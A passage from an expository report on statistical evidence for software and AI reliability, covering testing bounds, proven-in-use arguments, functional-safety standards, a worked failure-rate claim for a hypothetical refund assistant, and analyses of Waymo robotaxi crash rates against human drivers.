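The fourth condition is easy to meet but weak, because 101 tests without a failure show with 95% confidence only that the probability of failure per test is below about 3%. The fifth is much stricter, because any failure means correcting the software and restarting the test. The list doesn't require the system and its use to stay the same after testing, although the claim depends on this.

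Söhnlein and Saglietti give a similar list but add that the failure probability should be roughly the same for all inputs. They think this is realistic for components with restricted functions. The refund assistant breaks this condition if its failure probability is 0.0002 on routine requests and 0.01 on unusual ones. The condition is unnecessary if the sample is representative, because only the overall share of failures matters. When it does hold, though, getting the mix of requests wrong has little effect on the estimate.

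The Sizewell B nuclear plant shows what the method can do in good conditions. British regulators require a probabilistic safety assessment of a nuclear plant, so the software in its protection system needs a failure probability. Tests on 5,000 simulated demands supported a claimed failure probability of 0.001. These tests were part of the independent checks that the regulator required.

Even there, the claim covers the overall mix of emergencies, not each kind. An event that made up 0.2% of expected demands would get ten of the 5,000 tests. If all ten passed, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate for that event would still be 26%.

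### Proven in use

A developer can also point to past operation. Standards call a component "proven in use" if its operating record is long and relevant enough to count as evidence. Salako and Muhammad mention that ISO 26262, the main functional-safety standard for cars, includes such arguments. *IEC 61508* has an annex on them.

The argument uses the same statistics as a test, but nobody designed the record to meet the conditions those statistics require. Söhnlein and Saglietti describe how engineers filtered the record of a software-based automatic gear control. They chose one function and the inputs relevant to it, identified sequences of runs whose behaviour did not depend on earlier runs, and extracted a representative set of independent runs. They checked those runs for errors before calculating a bound. A claim of at most one failure in 10,000 runs at 99% confidence requires 46,052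 correct runs to remain after filtering.

Suppose the refund assistant's supplier offers a record of two million decisions at another retailer, with no wrongful refunds recorded. Taken at face value, this gives an upper bound of 1.5 in a million on the rate of wrongful refunds. But only 600,000 of the decisions came after the last model update, and staff checked a random 30,000 of those. The checked decisions came from 12,000 customers, so keeping one per customer leaves 12,000 decisions and a bound of 250 in a million.

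The customers may also differ. If unusual requests made up 1% of the other retailer's trade but are 5% of this one's, the bound rises fivefold to 0.00125. Bishop and Povyakalo interpret this kind of correction as discarding tests that don't fit the new profile. Here, the effect is the same as counting only 2,400 of the two million decisions.

Later changes can invalidate what remains of the claim. After a change of model, the record is no longer evidence about the current product, and the same may be true after a new tool is added or customers start asking for different things. The claim also depends on how the supplier chose which record to present. If the supplier has ten such customers, each with 12,000 decisions, and the true failure rate is 0.00025 per decision, there is a 40% chance that at least one customer's record contains no failures.

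### Whether software should have a failure probability

Some standards reject this kind of calculation. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) quotes two of them. *DO-178C*, the guidance for aviation software, states that the likelihood of a software error "cannot be quantified in the same way as for random hardware failures". The US military standard *MIL-STD-882E* states that the failure probability of a software function "cannot be based on historical data", which, taken literally, rules out proven-in-use arguments.

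Aviation guidance relies on development assurance, in which developers write precise requirements, trace each one through the design and code, and test whether the program meets it. The best argument for this approach is that a failure rate of one in a billion hours is far too low for anyone to confirm by testing, so the figure would look like a measurement but rest almost entirely on judgement. Developers given a failure budget might also be tempted to tolerate a known fault that they ought to repair.

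The point about untestable rates hardly applies to the refund assistant, because a retailer can test for a failure rate of one in a thousand. The point about known faults still applies, so staff who discover the gift-card fault should fix it even if the total failure rate is within the bound.

Development assurance is harder for language models because nobody can find and inspect the part of the model that implements the 30-day return rule. According to the Bureau of Indian Standards text, developers of AI functions rely less on specifications and more on data. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* considers tables that would prescribe AI methods for each integrity level. Those methods would have to be as effective as the established ones at the same level, and the paper says it is doubtful that anyone could support such a claim in practice.

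Someone who accepts only development assurance can hold that position consistently by keeping language models out of critical functions. According to *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (2022), *IEC 61508* does not recommend AI at level 2 or above, partly because AI may make behaviour less predictable and designs harder to verify. The retailer could follow the same policy by having a short conventional program make the final decision on every refund.

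Reliability theorists such as Littlewood and Strigini reply that the probability describes uncertainty about which inputs will arrive and which of them will cause a failure. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) concludes that software failures "cannot be measured at random" because they are systematic, but a failure with a systematic cause can still occur at random times. Customers with gift cards arrive by chance, even though the cause of the gift-card fault is fixed.

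Their strongest argument is that leaving out a failure rate amounts to assuming it is zero. If a protection system's hardware fails on 0.0001 of demands and its software on 0.001, leaving out the software makes the total too low by a factor of eleven.

This definition of probability applies readily to a language model, but the evidence is the weak point because the theorists' calculation requires a known operational profile, a stable system and a good oracle. A language model in public use may lack all three.

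The two sides are closer than the quotations suggest. A theorist can agree that software differs from hardware, because every copy of a program has the same faults, whereas relays break separately. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* says that reading safety levels simply as tolerable failure rates does the standards a disservice, but also that AI designers need a rough idea of the size of the target. Inspecting a language model's design reveals so little that a measured failure rate may be the best evidence available, though it can only support claims about rates high enough to test.

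### What the AI standards ask for in late 2026

For cars, ISO 21448, whose current edition dates from 2022, covers hazards that arise even when no component is faulty, as when a camera system works as designed but can't recognise a pedestrian in fog. Salako and Muhammad describe its aim as avoiding unreasonable risk from such functional insufficiencies through measures in design, testing and operation. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024 and already marked for revision, adapts ISO 21448 and ISO 26262 to AI. It has sections on combining quantitative targets with qualitative arguments, periodically re-evaluating the safety argument, and reapproving a model after retraining.

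The American standard UL 4600 provides a structure for examining the evidence behind an autonomous product's safety claims. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) group it with approaches that set high-level objectives without prescribing how to meet them. In their own templates for systems that use machine learning, developers list "defeaters", or reasons to doubt a claim, next to the evidence for it. For the retailer, one defeater would be that the clerks who checked the decisions also wrote the assistant's instructions. Bloomfield and colleagues want to combine such doubts with statistical confidence, but they say the rules for doing so are still a research topic. Assessors can often judge only qualitatively whether a doubt still matters.

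ISO/IEC TR 5469, for industrial equipment, gives guidance, not requirements. It suggests including rare but harmful events in the input data in proportion to their risk instead of their actual frequency. This is sensible for finding faults, but it breaks the first condition for statistical testing, so testers have to reweight the results before claiming a failure rate. The report also describes independently trained models as unlikely to err on the same test cases, though it recommends checking for common causes. In the experiments with coding agents, many programs tended to err on the same cases.

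A successor that sets requirements, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is still in preparation. According to DIN's German project notice, *Artificial intelligence*, the first part covers both AI used inside safety functions and conventional safety functions used to guard an AI system. The third part contains examples, and the comment period on its ISO/IEC committee draft closed in April 2026.

The third edition of *IEC 61508* will refer to that work. A draft scope from BSI, the British standards body, sorts AI technology into classes. The standard would apply directly to class I, which existing functional-safety methods can handle, but to class II only together with TS 22440. A language model that decides refunds clearly doesn't belong in class I. The draft of the software part, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), keeps a binding annex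 on choosing development techniques.

IEC registered the final text of the software part in June 2026. Another part, with a revised annex on proven-in-use arguments, is still at the voting stage, which closes on 13 November (IEC, 2026). The 61508 Association expects the third edition in early 2027 (*Standards Development*), so the 2010 edition still applies.

Hsu and colleagues report that American banking guidance from April 2026 leaves generative AI and agents outside the scope of model risk management. They propose that banks make a bounded claim about each deployed agent, identifying it by its model version, surrounding software, tools, credentials, hosting and accountable owner. The claim would also include its expiry date and the changes that would void it. Other changes would require only partial retesting. For instance, a new courier-tracking tool might affect only cases involving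 late parcels.

### A claim for the refund assistant

The retailer can write such a claim with the methods described above. Its 3,000 failure-free requests, 150 of them unusual, gave a bound of 0.001 at 95% confidence. That bound holds only if the profile is exactly right, so staff check another 90 unusual requests and again find no failures. The bound now holds for any unusual share between 5% and 8%.

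Staff also caught all 50 wrongful refunds that the retailer planted among the decisions. As before, allowing for failures that staff may still have missed raises the bound slightly, to 0.0011, and lowers the combined confidence to 90%.

A monthly audit of 3,000 random requests could show the retailer that the claim is false. If the failure rate is within the bound, the audit has at most about a 5% chance of finding seven or more wrongful refunds. No formula gives the expiry date, which depends on a judgement about how quickly customers and their requests change.

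| Element | Wording of the claim |
|---|---|
| Unit | Wrongful refunds per request, counting everything from the customer's first message to the decision as one request |
| Bound | At most 11 in 10,000 |
| Confidence | 90%, allowing for chance in the sample and for failures that staff missed |
| Profile | Ordinary requests from this retailer's customers, 5% to 8% of them unusual; deliberate attempts to trick the assistant excluded |
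| Version | The model, instructions, tools, policy text and hosting in use on 1 October 2026, with a fresh session for every request |
| Evidence | 3,090 clean requests from different customers, 240 of them unusual |
| Oracle | Clerks who applied the written policy and caught 50 of 50 planted wrongful refunds |
| Expiry | 31 December 2026, or earlier if the version changes, the unusual share leaves its range, or a monthly audit finds seven or more wrongful refunds |

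## Autonomous vehicles as a test of the method

Driverless taxis are one of the few AI systems with a long public record of ordinary use, and researchers worked out in advance how long that record would have to be. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report from the American policy institute RAND, asked how far autonomous cars would have to drive to show that they cause no more deaths per mile than American drivers do. The national rate was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If every mile is an independent trial with that chance of a death, the usual formula gives

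(1 − 0.0000000109)^n = 0.05, and therefore n ≈ 275 million miles.

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

Showing that the cars are safer than human drivers can take much longer. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) cites RAND's estimate that demonstrating a 20% improvement would take 5 billion miles. Over that distance, human drivers would cause about 54 deaths and the safer cars about 44, a difference that is barely statistically significant at the 95% confidence level.

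Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not demonstrate safety before release. The miles eventually accumulated after release. By the end of June 2026, Waymo, the largest American operator with public mileage figures, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver.

### Crashes and injuries

Waymo compares its crashes with police records of human driving in the same areas. Waymo researchers published the method in a peer-reviewed journal article, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025). They found that over 56.7 million miles, Waymo's crash rate was not significantly higher than that of human drivers for any of 11 types of crash. On its website, the company now applies the same method to its full 271.3 million miles.

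The main independent check is *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). It covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. The researchers made their own judgments about the crashes, but took the mileage from Waymo and the crash descriptions from operators' reports.

| Analysis | Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction (95% interval) |
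|---|---|---|---|---|
| IIHS, 50 million miles | Serious enough to report to police | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% (60% to 75%) |
| IIHS, 50 million miles | Any injury | 0.28 | 1.49 | 81% (68% to 89%) |
| Waymo, 271 million miles | Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% (79% to 85%) |
| Waymo, 271 million miles | Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% (77% to 85%) |
| Waymo, 271 million miles | Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% (85% to 99%) |

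The intervals for Waymo's figures are exact Poisson intervals for the crash counts implied by its percentages, with the human rates treated as known. They therefore allow for chance but not for a badly chosen benchmark. The reductions in injuries are too large for chance to be a serious explanation, so the remaining doubts are about the method's assumptions.

### Deaths

Waymo has driven almost exactly the distance that Kalra and Paddock calculated, but their calculation requires a record with no deaths. Waymo's website doesn't show whether its record meets that requirement, because it combines fatal crashes with serious-injury crashes, for a total of about three.

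The national death rate is also the wrong comparison for a fleet, because it counts deaths, while a fleet's record includes every fatal crash that involves one of its cars. A two-car collision that kills one person adds one death to the national count but goes on the records of both cars. In the IIHS data, human drivers were involved in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. At that rate, 136 million miles without a fatal crash would be enough to support the claim, and human drivers would be involved in about six fatal crashes over Waymo's full distance.

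Waymo's fatal crash rate would be significantly lower than the human rate if it had no more than one fatal crash in that distance. If all three of the serious crashes were fatal, the difference would not be significant, because a fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have a 15% chance of three or fewer fatal crashes. Waymo says it has not driven far enough to compare deaths. Even if its true rate were 80% below the human rate, it would have about a one in three chance of two or more fatal crashes, too many for a significant result.

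Teoh and colleagues found no deaths in the 50 million miles they studied. Human drivers would have been involved in about 1.1 fatal crashes on average over that distance, with a 33% chance of being involved in none.

### Chosen cities and roads

Waymo chooses where its cars drive, and driving only on easy roads would make them look safer than they are. Waymo did not run driverless cars on freeways during the IIHS study, so Teoh and colleagues removed freeway driving from the human figures. Waymo's benchmark also excludes freeway driving.

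Crash rates also vary within a city. If robotaxis spend more time than other cars in a crowded centre, a citywide benchmark is too low and makes them look worse. Waymo therefore weights the human crash rate in each small area by the miles its cars drive there. Teoh and colleagues used whole urban areas, so their San Francisco figures include Oakland and other surrounding places.

This choice matters a great deal in San Francisco, where the human injury-crash rate is 1.27 per million miles in the IIHS study and 6.71 in Waymo's. Waymo also raises its benchmark by about 47% to allow for injury crashes that people never report. In Phoenix, that correction explains the whole gap between the two human rates, 1.33 and 1.95. In San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark is still 3.6 times the IIHS rate after accounting for the correction, presumably mostly because the city's centre is more dangerous than the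 region around it. The crash rate of Waymo's own vehicles in San Francisco is 0.67, which is 47% below even the lower IIHS benchmark.

Neither analysis adjusts for speed limits or time of day. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study happened on roads with limits of 25 miles an hour or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. If Waymo's cars drive mostly on slow streets, they would cause fewer injuries regardless of how good the software is. But 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human drivers' crashes, so the cars may do more of their driving at night, when crash rates are higher.

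### Software releases during the count

Waymo's total combines many versions of its software and hardware, so the average understates the newest version's safety if that version is better than the old ones and overstates it if it is worse. Waymo drove about 51 million miles between April and June 2026, or roughly 17 million a month. If a release had caused serious injuries at the same rate as human drivers throughout June, it would have added only three or four crashes to the total, and the overall reduction would still have been almost 90%.

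Waymo does not split the data by release because smaller samples make the results less certain. *Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks*, an early paper by its researchers, reported 0.41 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 0.67 today. The increase is weak evidence that the cars have become worse, because the early figure is based on only about three crashes in 7.1 million miles, which is consistent with any rate from about 0.1 to 1.2. The mix of cities has also changed.

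Teoh and colleagues report that the injury crash rate fell from 0.66 per million miles in 2023 to 0.20 in 2024, though these rates come from six crashes in 2023 and eight in 2024. For a new software release, Waymo relies on its own tests and acceptance criteria. An outside assessor using miles driven on earlier releases as evidence would need reason to believe that the new release was no worse, as with any software update.

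### New places and weather

Waymo's published comparison covers Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta, none of which gets much snow. By August 2026, Waymo's cars were also driving in Denver (Metzger, 2026, *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault*). Their record in the five warmer areas is weak evidence of how safely they drive in a Denver winter.

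A low average crash rate can also hide a dangerous condition. Suppose 5% of future miles were on snow, and the cars had serious-injury crashes there at ten times the ordinary human rate. Their overall rate would still be about 45% below the human rate.

Early driving in a new city usually produces too few crashes to estimate the crash rate precisely. In Austin, Teoh and colleagues counted two police-reportable crashes in about half a million miles, a rate 3% above that of human drivers. With so few crashes, the true rate could have been far lower or several times higher. They warn that their results may not apply to future locations or to other companies.

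New kinds of road bring similar uncertainty. Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis in June 2026 after several drove past ramp closures into construction sites (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*).

### Which crashes count

Robotaxi operators must report far more crashes than human drivers do. Until June 2025, federal rules covered almost any physical contact, while people fail to report about half of all crashes to the police. Comparing the raw counts would be unfair to Waymo. In the IIHS data, its driverless cars had 372 reported crashes, or 7.4 per million miles, 83% above the human rate of police-reported crashes.

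To make the counts comparable, the IIHS researchers read every crash description and asked whether a reasonable person would have told the police. They kept 64 of the 372 crashes, including doubtful cases. If they dismissed too many, Waymo would look safer than it is. Waymo's rate would equal the human one if they had wrongly dismissed 139 of the other 308. Of the crashes they dismissed across all companies, 16% had some record of police involvement. Returning 16% of Waymo's dismissed crashes to the count would reduce its advantage from 68% to about 44%.

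The operators' crash descriptions may be incomplete. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026), a single-author preprint, used a language model to classify federal crash reports and compared the model's answers with separately recorded facts. In 7.5% of injury crashes, the model classified the crash as not worth reporting to police because the description never mentioned the injury. The recorded points of contact showed that the automated car had struck the other vehicle in 26 crashes, but the model identified only seven of them. Human readers of these descriptions could be misled in the same way.

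Waymo's analysis relies on police reports to identify serious injuries, and it doesn't count a crash in that category if Waymo can't obtain the report in time. The analysis counts about three such crashes, so including two missed ones would lower the estimated reduction from 95% to 91%.

A crash is also less likely to injure someone when the robotaxi is empty, as it was in about half of Waymo's police-reportable crashes in the IIHS study. Among crashes above a set severity, Jang found that 28% caused an injury when the driverless car was empty, compared with 44% when it was occupied and 66% for human-driven vehicles. Raising the IIHS injury rate in proportion to account for empty cars would still leave it about 70% below the human rate. Waymo points out that airbags deploy even in empty cars, and that its reduction in crashes that deploy airbags is just as large.

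Crash rates leave out failures that don't cause a collision. Thubron's *NHTSA opens investigation into Waymo after robotaxi hits child near school* describes an earlier federal investigation into a robotaxi that drove around a stopped school bus while children were getting off. That is dangerous even if the car hits nobody. Cars that block a junction, as in the San Francisco power cut, don't add to the crash rate either unless something hits them.

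### Which human drivers

Both analyses compare Waymo with all drivers in the area, including people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. This is the right benchmark for estimating whether replacing average driving with robotaxis would reduce crashes, but it is too lenient for judging whether a robotaxi drives as well as a sober, attentive person.

Researchers have also compared autonomous vehicles with narrower groups of human drivers. A study by the reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo found that, over about 25 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer injury liability claims than drivers overall and 90% fewer than drivers of cars from model years 2018 to 2021, so the age of the human-driven cars explains little of the difference. Chen and Shladover's *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) used Uber drivers in San Francisco, whose work is closer to a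 robotaxi's, but had only about a million driverless miles from Waymo.

A benchmark of unimpaired drivers would be more demanding, but nobody knows how many miles people drive while sober and attentive. Researchers can remove drunk drivers' crashes from the records, but to calculate a crash rate they also need to remove the miles those drivers drove while drunk.

Waymo's record shouldn't be treated as representative of the whole industry. Other operators do not publish the mileage needed to calculate a crash rate, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), and a company with poor results has less reason to publish it.

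### Counting miles or testing scenarios

In scenario-based testing, developers create dangerous situations in a simulator or on a test track instead of waiting for them to occur on the road. For example, they may have a pedestrian step out from behind a parked van. In their paper on such testing, Zhao and colleagues define a probability of failure per scenario, which is the probability of failure on demand with each scenario counted as one demand.

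They use a simple model to compare the two ways of testing. A car has one fault, which makes it fail with probability q per scenario. If a test reveals the fault, engineers remove it completely without adding another. Driving ordinary miles amounts to testing scenarios at their natural frequencies, so after t scenarios

expected remaining failure probability = q · (1 − q)^t.

For scenario-based testing, (1 − q)^t becomes the chance that the chosen tests all miss the fault.

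Suppose testers divide driving into 100 classes of scenario and have time for 10,000 tests. A fault affects only one class, where it causes a failure in 1% of cases. Scenario-based testers run 100 tests in each class, so they have a 63% chance of finding the fault. Whether sampling from ordinary driving would do better depends on how common that class is on the road.

| Share of driving in the faulty class | Failures per million scenarios before testing | Expected after mile-based testing | Expected after scenario-based testing |
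|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10 | 9 | 4 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 0.05 | 366 |

Scenario-based testing does better when the faulty class is rare, because ordinary driving would include only about ten examples of it. When the class is common, mile-based testing provides about a thousand examples and does better. The two methods do equally well when the class makes up 1% of driving. Zhao and colleagues therefore find that neither method is always better. In this example, choosing the wrong method is also far worse when the fault is common.

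Estimating a failure rate is a different aim from finding faults, and it would require the reweighting and simulator checks described earlier. There is also no obvious target for a failure rate per scenario, because human crash rates are measured per mile.

Scenario tests can still provide evidence about deaths, even though autonomous vehicles have driven too few miles to estimate the death rate directly. Waymo simulated its software in reconstructions of fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona. It reports that the software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. But because the reconstructions cover only situations in which people crashed, they can't show how often the software would cause a fatal crash that a human driver would have avoided.

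### Driving compared with a general-purpose assistant

Several premises are easier to check for a robotaxi than for the refund assistant. The car records its own mileage, and a serious crash is hard to miss. Federal rules require operators to report crashes, so outsiders can examine cases the company might prefer to ignore. Police and traffic records also provide a human benchmark, which the retailer would have to create by auditing its clerks. An operator can keep its cars off freeways or out of the snow, while a general-purpose assistant must handle whatever people type.

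Driving is much harder to assess because the required failure rate is much lower. The retailer can test for one wrongful refund in a thousand in an afternoon, but a robotaxi operator needs hundreds of millions of miles to estimate how often its cars are involved in deaths. The retailer can also replay old requests on a new version. A recorded drive has the same weakness as an agent's log, because other drivers and pedestrians would have reacted differently if the new software had braked earlier or changed lanes.
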